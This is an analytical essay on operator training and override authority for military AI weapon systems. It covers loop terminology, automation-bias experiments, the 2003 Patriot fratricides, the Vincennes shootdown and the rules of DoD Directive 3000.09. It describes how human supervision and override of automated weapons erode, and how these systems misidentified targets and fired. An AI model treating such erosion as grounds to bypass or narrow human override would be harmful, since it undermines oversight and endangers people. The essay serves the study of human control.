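# Operator training and override authority for military AI systems, from testing to proven reliability

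## Control modes, kinds of override and stages of maturity

Military AI systems find objects, classify them, and recommend or carry out attacks on them. In some, a person has to approve each attack. Others fire by themselves while a person supervises, and a few run from activation to attack with nobody able to step in. Weapons this automated predate the current interest in AI. Engineers developed the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend warships against missiles, in the 1970s. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a human-supervised automatic mode, because some attacks on bases and vehicles come too fast for a person to respond.

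An armed force that adopts a military AI system has to decide how deeply to train its operators and what power they keep to stop or overrule the system. Both decisions can change as the system goes from a prototype on a test range to one with years of service, but it is hard to determine what should change and on what evidence.

A hypothetical but fairly ordinary system defends an air base against small drones. Radar, cameras and radio receivers monitor the sky around the base. Software combines their data, labels each object as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a bird or something else, and matches each hostile drone to a weapon, either a gun or a small interceptor drone that rams its target. An operator sits at a console and answers to the commander of the base's air defence. Friendly drones and the occasional helicopter share the airspace, and there is a village beyond the fence.

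### From detection to attack

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. The US manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the steps in order as find, fix (establish the position), track, target and engage. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) describes the version used against drones. Defenders detect something, then locate, track and identify it. If it is a threat, they choose a weapon, attack, check whether the attack worked, and decide whether to attack again. They usually have minutes to do all of this.

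Identification matters most for preventing wrong engagements, which are attacks on things the defenders should have left alone. A wrong engagement that hits one's own or allied forces is called fratricide. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that telling friend from foe is especially hard when both sides fly commercially available drones, as in Ukraine. Formal permission to fire comes late in the chain. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for the study of air power, places final approval in the "target" step, after the crew has confirmed what the object is and checked the rules on the use of force.

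The usual vocabulary for where a person stands at that point borrows the image of a control loop. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three positions:

- Human in the loop: the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- Human on the loop: the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. Researchers call this kind of work supervisory control.
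- Human out of the loop: once switched on, the system attacks and no person can step in before it does.

Scharre counts a person as out of the loop when that person cannot observe and correct the system "in time", so the category depends partly on timing. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's earlier wording, which describes robots that can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, that wording fits almost no weapon, since a person has to activate it.

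Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College objects to all three loop terms. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to use it, so the answer depends on where one starts drawing the loop. This seems right about responsibility but is less helpful for overrides. Careful planning the day before does nothing for a helicopter that the gun is already tracking. Whether anyone can still save it depends only on the last part of the chain from design to firing, and the three loop terms are useful for describing that part.

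By contrast, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A system that picks its own targets therefore counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, a point Schraagen stresses in *Bounded Autonomy*.

A loop position is often a setting rather than a fixed property of the machine. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, according to which the operator makes the final call on whether to engage and is therefore in the loop. The base-defence system likewise has a mode for each position, and the commander chooses among them.

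### Kinds of override

An override is any action by which a person stops, changes or reverses what the system is doing. Kinds of override differ in when they work and how much else they affect.

With a human in the loop, the system fires only if the operator approves, so it holds its fire if the operator is distracted or the link to the console fails. With a human on the loop, the system continues an attack it has already begun unless the operator vetoes it, so a distracted operator has in effect agreed to the attack.

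After launch, an operator can save a wrongly chosen target only by aborting the weapon in flight. This requires a munition that can change course and a working link to it. Most makers of loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target, advertise both. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that makers advertise these weapons as having an operator who authorises each strike, monitors the munition over a two-way datalink, and keeps an "abort/wave-off" capability. On the base, the operator might be able to recall an interceptor drone but cannot recall a burst from the gun, so choosing the gun rules out an in-flight abort.

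Changing the control mode affects every later attack. An operator who sees the software mislabel one friendly drone can move the system from on the loop to in the loop, so that it waits for approval before each attack. Designers have to provide for this in advance. *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, assumes that states will build "reentry" command pathways into fully autonomous weapons so that people can take control back.

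Switching the system off is the most drastic override and sometimes the only one left. Schraagen notes that the crews who supervise guns such as Phalanx could physically disable them if they stopped responding to commands. Switching off also carries the greatest risk, because it leaves a base with no automatic defence against drones that really are hostile. Pettyjohn and Campbell recount that militias launched two drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq on 17 October 2023. US forces shot one down, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several Americans. A mistaken override can also let a hostile drone through, so an operator needs grounds for stopping the system as well as the means to do it.

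### The right to override and the ability to do it

Override authority is the recognised right of a named person to use an override. On the base, the commander's orders might give the operator authority to veto any attack. The veto works only if it takes effect within the decision window, which runs from when the operator sees what the system proposes to the last moment when it can be stopped. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, understand that something is wrong, choose a response and act, and the signal has to reach the weapon. If these steps take longer than the window, the operator is out of the loop in practice, regardless of the supervision described in the manual.

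A longer delay also lets a failing system do more harm. Scharre uses the term damage potential for the damage such a system could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how hazardous the task is and how long correction takes. If the base's gun started treating friendly drones as hostile, the number of wrong engagements would at worst be roughly the gun's maximum rate of engagement multiplied by the delay, limited by its ammunition. Requiring approval for each shot can hold that number to one, provided the operator catches the error after the first shot.

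An operator can lack other things besides time. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
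- the ability to predict what the system will do

Each is a matter of degree. When they are weak, a person fills the operator's role to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, but has little or no power over what happens. Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have called this nominal human control.

One proposed remedy is a minimum delay. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group ARI, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. This would guarantee the operator some time, but they could still scan the recommendation for five seconds and approve it without understanding it. Defences against fast missiles may also be unable to wait that long.

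Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible, because an enemy jams the link, the attack is too fast, or there are more systems than people to watch them. People then have to exercise control in advance, by limiting where and when the system may operate and setting conditions for aborting. Someone can also have the ability to override a system without the right to do so. A technician standing next to the power supply can stop the base-defence system but may have no authority to stop it.

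### Rule-based and learned systems

How well an operator can predict a system depends a good deal on its design. Schraagen describes Phalanx and Goalkeeper as using no AI. Once a person activates them, they search for and engage anything that matches a preset profile, such as an angle of approach and a range of speeds, within limits that operators set. They will also destroy a friendly aircraft that fits the profile. This is a serious flaw, but a crew that knows the profile can predict which friendly flights are in danger and keep them away.

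A machine-learned system has no such rule to read. Its developers train it on large numbers of examples, and it classifies new objects by patterns that even they may find hard to state. In familiar conditions it may do far better than a hand-written rule, particularly at telling a small drone from a bird. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says that in unfamiliar conditions performance falls unpredictably and without warning, and that the system can be wrong while reporting high confidence. ARI campaigns on the subject and puts the point strongly, but Schraagen, who sets out to calm fears about "killer robots", has much the same worry, arguing that drones with AI that performs well in peacetime tests are not robust enough for war.

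Rule-based systems are brittle too, and Scharre's warning that automated systems may fail badly beyond the bounds of their programming applies to them. They differ from learned systems in whether people can find those bounds in advance. For Scharre, effective control depends partly on the operator's ability to predict how a system will behave, including when it will fail. People can get some of that knowledge by reading a rule-based system's design, but for a learned system they have to get most of it from tests. Many systems will mix the two. In the base-defence system, for example, a learned classifier labels the object, and fixed rules limit where and at what the gun may fire.

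Learning and autonomy are separate properties. Phalanx selects and attacks targets with no learned component, while some learned software cannot fire weapons and only recommends targets or courses of action to a commander. The technology company Scale AI, for example, has described AI agents that would plan multi-step operations and propose options to human staff. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such agents fall among the Pentagon's categories.

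With this kind of software, operators can always technically withhold approval, and they may have hours or longer to decide. The danger is that they stop checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny or to miss what it fails to flag. It can lead operators to approve a bad recommendation, resulting in a wrong engagement that appears in the record to be a human decision.

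### Four stages of maturity

People learn more about a system as it moves from the laboratory into service. Four stages are enough to describe most of that learning.

| Stage | Who runs the system | What people know | What they do not yet know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental testing | Engineers and the maker's staff | Whether the parts work as designed, in conditions the testers chose | How ordinary crews will use it and how an enemy will respond |
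| Operational testing with real crews | Military operators, against a stand-in enemy | How crew and system perform together in realistic trials | How often rare failures occur, and what happens in conditions nobody thought to try |
| First fielding | A few units on real operations | How it copes with real sites, real air traffic and perhaps real attacks | Whether the early results hold elsewhere |
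| Wide use with a record | Many units over a long period | A failure rate for particular software versions and conditions | What a new update, site or enemy tactic will do to that rate |

Tested conditions are the range of places, targets, weather, interference and enemy behaviour for which test evidence exists. Demonstrated reliability is a failure rate that test or field evidence supports, and it holds only for those conditions and the software version used. Both can be narrower than they look. Pettyjohn and Campbell criticise the Pentagon's trials of counter-drone prototypes because testers often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which creates false confidence. Schraagen makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Their developers did most of their testing in sunny California and Arizona, then struggled with broken traffic lights and pigeons on the road.

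Time in service alone is weak evidence of reliability. If no hostile drone approaches the base for two years, operators will have learned a good deal about how the system responds to birds and helicopters but almost nothing about how it handles an attack.

### Training and authority as two curves

Evidence of a system's reliability grows roughly through the four stages. It is natural to expect operator training to become less deep, and people to keep less authority over the system's attacks, as this evidence grows, since a system with a good record leaves the operator less to do and so, apparently, less to know.

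Deveraux treats operator certification and the authority to use a weapon as separate pillars of policy, and argues that planning by a trained and certified staff can supply the human judgment that launching an autonomous weapon requires. On that view, training beforehand matters more when humans give up control over the final moments. Deveraux also cautions against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels of command. Better training could therefore let a more junior officer hold that authority, which a single curve for "human authority" would not show.

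The authority curve is several curves, one for each kind of override. Scharre treats risk as a combination of the probability of a failure and its consequences. A good record lowers the estimated probability within the tested conditions, but it does not change the consequences of any one failure. Wide use may make those consequences worse, because every copy of the system can carry the same flaw. Scharre warns of mass fratricide, with large numbers of weapons attacking friendly forces at once. An armed force might therefore reasonably stop requiring approval of each shot but keep the power to change mode or switch everything off.

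The need for training may not follow the operator's level of authority. An operator who no longer approves each attack must still recognise a rare failure and judge whether current conditions resemble the tested ones. Operators get less practice at this as real failures become rarer, so the need for training could hold steady or rise while routine approvals disappear. It could also fall while authority stays high, if a better display leaves less to learn. A system can also move back to the left on the graph. A software update or an unfamiliar type of enemy drone can suddenly take the base-defence system outside its tested conditions, even with the same operator at the console.

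## Why human supervision weakens as a system becomes more reliable

A supervisor is there mostly to catch the machine's mistakes, and people tend to get worse at this as the machine gets better. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic early statement of the problem. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the automation, take over when it fails, and do the parts they could not automate. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot keep watching closely when almost nothing happens, and that they lose manual skills they do not use. The first supervisors of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors have not. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment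 in operator training.

### How rare failures wear down checking

Suppose the software in the base-defence system labels 200 objects a day and an operator takes 20 seconds to check one label against the camera picture. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) In early trials the software gets one label in 20 wrong, so the operator finds an error after about seven minutes of checking. Some years later it gets one in 10,000 wrong, so finding an error takes about 56 hours of checking, and one occurs every 50 days. If three operators share the work in shifts, each finds an error about once every five months.

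Checking labels feels like a waste of time long before that point, and it usually is. Checking a label that is almost certainly right also takes attention away from answering the radio and keeping the log, so the operator starts only glancing at the labels. Meanwhile, the operator gets less practice at telling drones from birds by eye and at working the controls by hand. When a wrong label finally comes, the operator has to catch it and stop the gun within the decision window, with less recent practice than at any earlier stage.

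The base is still at least as safe as it was in the trials, even though the operator catches fewer errors. Suppose the operator caught 80% of bad labels in the trials and now catches 20%. In the trials, one label in 100 was wrong and got past the operator. Now it is one in 12,500, because the software has improved far more than the operator has declined. A planner who still assumes the operator catches 80% will underestimate the risk, expecting one uncaught error in 50,000 labels when the true rate is four times as high. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, since engineers tend to fix the obvious faults first.

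### Experiments on watching automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known laboratory evidence. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a fixed share of malfunctions throughout. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the fixed share were substantially worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions the routine missed.

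*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automated routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at its high setting and nine (56.25%) at its low setting, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. After the fourth block, participants whose routine alternated between the settings caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with an unvarying routine stayed low. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. Participants who had worked with the unvarying routine then improved, but they never did as well as those whose routine had alternated.

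When the automation's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether that reliability was high or low, so the experiment doesn't quite show, as is usually claimed, that reliable automation makes people complacent. People using the less reliable automation had seven of its misses to find every ten minutes and still did poorly, so rarity cannot have been the cause. They seem to have done poorly because they had a settled idea of how the automation behaved. However, the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of reliability itself, and its higher reliability level, 87.5%, is far below what anyone would accept in a weapon. A mature weapon will usually be both highly reliable and consistent, so its operators will face the same consistency that seems to have hurt performance here. But the experiment does not show how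 much worse human monitoring gets as reliability rises from 90% to 99.9%.

In a less often quoted result from the 1993 paper, participants detected failures very efficiently when watching the system was their only task, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that the lapse comes from competition for attention, and an air-base commander might conclude that the operator should have no other duties. That is probably good advice, but the participants worked in half-hour sessions with frequent malfunctions, and the result may not hold for a night shift in which nothing happens.

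Laboratory evidence for rapid loss of skill is weaker. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting decline in performance when people went back to manual control. If skill fades, it does so over weeks or months, and few experiments last long enough to measure that.

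Other researchers have varied how much of the job the automation does. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 such experiments using rank correlations, which run from +1 (more automation always goes with better performance) to −1 (always worse). The average was +0.51 for routine work. For people who had to take over by hand after a breakdown, it was −0.34 across nine experiments. Their performance fell most steeply when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation there was −0.90, though this comes from a handful of experiments. On the base, this would be the step from software that labels a drone to software that also picks the weapon and proposes to fire. Most participants were students, and none had trained beforehand on examples of the automation failing. Situational awareness declined in only five of the 11 experiments that measured it.

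Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that nobody can use simple experiments to deduce how such systems behave, and prefer to build design principles from evidence gathered in real settings. Research on driving gives some reason for this caution. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that in some earlier studies of partly automated cars, automation left drivers with a poorly balanced workload, while in others their workload was about the same as in manual driving.

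*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment closer to the decision an air-defence operator faces. Pilots flew with a computer that found and identified the target. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they decided whether to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. This is evidence that a human in the loop stays more alert than one who only watches, but it doesn't show that such a person would refuse a bad recommendation.

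### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Parasuraman's participants failed to notice what the automation had missed. Automation bias also includes accepting a wrong recommendation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had ten or seven seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested for the task and others as still undergoing testing.

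People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology. The differences are modest, and the measure counts every change of answer, including sensible ones, so it captures automation bias only indirectly. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

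None of these people were soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

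This result is encouraging, and it conflicts with the fear that soldiers defer to machines more than civilians do. But it doesn't show that military training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when most people had much more experience with AI. The exercise also lasted only 12 minutes, so the cadets had no long record of good advice from the AI to make them less watchful. The design could not test whether they would miss something that the AI failed to flag.

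The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did (44.4% against 45.1%), and describes this as algorithm aversion. The cadet figure is doubtful, however. It is based on almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice of any kind, so it seems to include cadets who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

Another result is more relevant to mature systems. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it often would be, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Fairly sceptical people deferred to it more simply because they had heard it was extensively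 tested, and crews will hear something similar about every weapon that passes its trials.

### The Patriot shootdowns

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how crews came to trust Patriot, a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the system since the late 1970s. He had warned the Army in advance and clearly feels vindicated, so he is not a neutral source.

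Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is more crowded and ambiguous. Early studies found that Patriot's engagement rules were too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence its actions. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

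The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about running Patriot in automatic mode. Engineers had upgraded the system from 1988 onwards to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, and the Army was very pleased with it. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, but it had no effect. The Army later reduced both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews.

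The record that inspired this confidence was weaker than it looked. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes one that Patriot missed, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The system had been running continuously for so long that its software tracked incoming missiles less precisely. Specialists had already written a fix, but nobody had treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. The Army's trust therefore grew out of perceived rather than demonstrated reliability.

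In March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry that Ding cites. Kelsey Atherton's account for Brookings, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, adds that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The crew reached headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The electronic signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also failed, either in the aircraft or at the battery.

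After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Crews put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. This improvised override turned a human on the loop into something like a human in the loop, except that approval was now a routine order about the launchers' status.

A little over a week later, radar interference produced a false track, and Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to be prepared, but either did not know or had forgotten under pressure that the batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because a target was already on the system's list, readying the launchers had the same effect as ordering an attack, and the first available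 launcher fired. Using its own radar on the final approach, the missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Accounts of this second incident differ. Brookings quotes a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, which found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would be a clear case of automation bias. In Hawley's account, nobody knowingly approved anything, and the failure was confusion about which mode the system was in. If the first account is right, operators need better grounds for doubting the system's recommendations. If Hawley's is right, they need a clearer control so that they realise when an order means "fire".

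Hawley wrote about the aftermath in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that phase of the war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were the fratricides. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the first 30 days, according to Brookings, so about one flight in 20,500 ended in a Patriot shootdown. Many of those flights never went near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher, but a crew could still have watched the system leave friendly aircraft alone for weeks. The error rate was tiny per flight but 18% per engagement. Crews and commanders who judge the system by its per-flight rate will trust it most in the rare minutes when it proposes to fire, which is when the per-engagement rate applies.

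An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army later gave Patriot a "Weapon Safe" setting, which requires an operator's explicit consent before an attack and replaces the standby workaround. Crews may now engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they still usually engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. The Army also retrained its crews, but Hawley considers the changes too small.

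The general who commissioned Hawley's investigation blamed a lack of vigilance, and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That explanation fits the 2003 cases only loosely, although the laboratory experiments make it plausible. The crew that shot down the Tornado were days into a war and believed that a missile was coming at them, so boredom is an unlikely cause. Complacency is much easier to see in the Army as an institution. Over 12 years it dropped its own warning against the automatic mode, cut back training and taught crews to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. By that standard, the crews had lost most of their control well before they reached Iraq.

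### The Navy's opposite habit

The US Navy's Aegis system, which protects warships, can also track, identify and fire at targets by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares how the two services run their systems.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic identification | One mode covers it | Three separate functions, which crews can switch on singly or together |
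| Automatic firing | Fires at threats that meet set parameters unless a person halts it | The same |
| Doctrine | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Prefers the judgment of the crew |
| Training | The Army's critics found that it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warns that the friend-or-foe equipment may malfunction |
| People | Crews inclined to trust the system without question | Several qualified sailors share the identification of a target, even in automatic modes |

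The technology alone does not explain why the two services came to rely on it to different degrees. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations increase or reduce automation bias through doctrine, staffing and training. This seems right, though the comparison is loose because ships and land batteries face different threats in different airspace. Two accidents in one service and one in the other are also too few to show which approach is safer.

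In July 1988, the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian fighter. They might have held their fire if they had believed the system's data.

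The Vincennes shootdown shows that a crew's readiness to overrule the software is no protection when their judgment is worse than the software's at that moment, and that distrust of a machine can make people quicker to shoot. According to the 1991 manual, the friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, crews must assume that the contact is an enemy. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. On the air base, an operator with the same distrust might override a correct "friendly drone" label and fire on the base's own aircraft.

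### Was it the software?

All of these explanations start after the system is in service. Ding, a political scientist, argues that this is too late, because most of the causes of the operators' fatal errors were already in place by then. Much military software has followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and the people who will use the system try it only near the end, when basic changes are too expensive.

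The Vincennes case is good evidence for this. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the contractor for Aegis, had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam. In the 1970s he pressed for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the rate themselves, in combat. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a Navy plane that was coming in to land, without alerting the crew. If so, some of them read accurate altitude data about the wrong aircraft, and Aegis "worked correctly" only in a narrow sense.

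Ding points out that Patriot's problems with friend-or-foe identification had already surfaced in exercises. Operational tests had also shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it later did with the Tornado. The developers did not correct the fault, and the Army did not mention it in training. A Pentagon advisory panel later wrote that it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.

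Ding contrasts this account with two older theories. Normal accident theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little slack between events. It fits the F/A-18 case, where interference between radars produced a false track, and a confusing order followed. It fits the Tornado case less well, because testers had predicted that error. High-reliability theory, developed from studies of places such as aircraft carriers, holds that experienced and wary organisations can run dangerous technology safely. Hawley finds that Patriot units lacked this experience and wariness. Ding replies that better operators would still have had very little time, and too little information, to overrule the Patriot's classification.

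In the third accident Ding describes, skilled users made things worse by working around a system they did not understand. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had grown used to running the ship's touch-screen steering in backup mode, partly because some of the automated functions made no sense to him. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The Patriot crews' use of standby was a similar workaround.

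The evidence for this as a general theory is thin. Ding chose three accidents and found a waterfall process behind each, but most military software of that era came from the same process, including many systems that never caused an accidental death. The contrasting case is the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Its developers at Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, worked closely with users and repaired it within 12 hours when it struggled under the load. That is impressive, but the performance of a scheduling tool over 17 days is little evidence about weapons.

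Ding's argument and Hawley's also conflict less than they first appear to, and Ding relies on Hawley as a witness. Bad development explains why Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile, but not why the Army ran the system in automatic mode after telling crews in 1984 not to, or why it cut their training. The two accounts differ on what could have saved the aircraft. Ding's case is stronger for the Tornado. With one minute to decide, no friendly signal and a poor picture of the airspace, even an alert and expert crew might well have fired, whereas fixing a known fault could have prevented the error. The F/A-18 shootdown depended much more on people, because the false track would have done no harm if the tactical director had known what the order to make the launchers ready would do.

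## What laws and military rules require

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and some of its rules address faults that the Patriot crews encountered in 2003. The 2023 version, Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon's controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. Such controls might have shown the tactical director what readying the launchers would do.

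The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably exempts much of the software that recommends targets to commanders, even though automation bias is one of the main dangers of using it. The directive is department policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval.

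### Testing, training and controls

Developers have to check a weapon's hardware and software and then test it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. These tests are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive does not quantify that confidence. It makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but leaves others to set them. This is reasonable in a policy that applies to everything from guided bombs to robot ships, but a programme manager cannot use it to work out how much testing is enough.

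A weapon also has to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, an interceptor drone that lost its target near the base's fence would have to do one or the other rather than go on searching over the village.

The directive requires each military service to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise judgment over the use of force. Each service must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do when an enemy is interfering with it. By Hawley's account, the Army's Patriot training before 2003 would have fallen well short of these requirements. But the directive sets no minimum hours or interval for requalifying, and it does not require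 crews to practise on examples of the system failing, so a service could meet the wording with a fairly minimal course.

Operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, and feedback on its status. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Switching off a function is a weaker power than stopping a particular attack. The directive expects the power to stop an attack only of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose design must let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This comes close to requiring that an override fit within the decision window. But the standard applies to the weapon's design, so a weapon could still count as operator-supervised if its crew were exhausted or badly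 trained.

After the first round of operational tests, the directive requires new tests whenever the system changes, to check that critical safety features still work. It treats a weapon as moving between operating states, such as "tracking" and "firing", and uses a matrix to describe which moves are possible. A new state requires extra tests, and a change to the possible moves may require a retest of the whole system. Suppose an update lets the base-defence system go straight from tracking to firing when many drones approach at once. The update adds no new states, so testers who examined each state separately would miss that the system can now skip the one in which the operator could have used a veto.

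The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, so an unfamiliar type of enemy drone could trigger new tests even if the software had not changed.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check plans and designs in the first review and mostly results in the second.

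| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Reliability | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed it in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders use adequate training, which the service reviews periodically |
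| Correcting faults | No separate check | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough |
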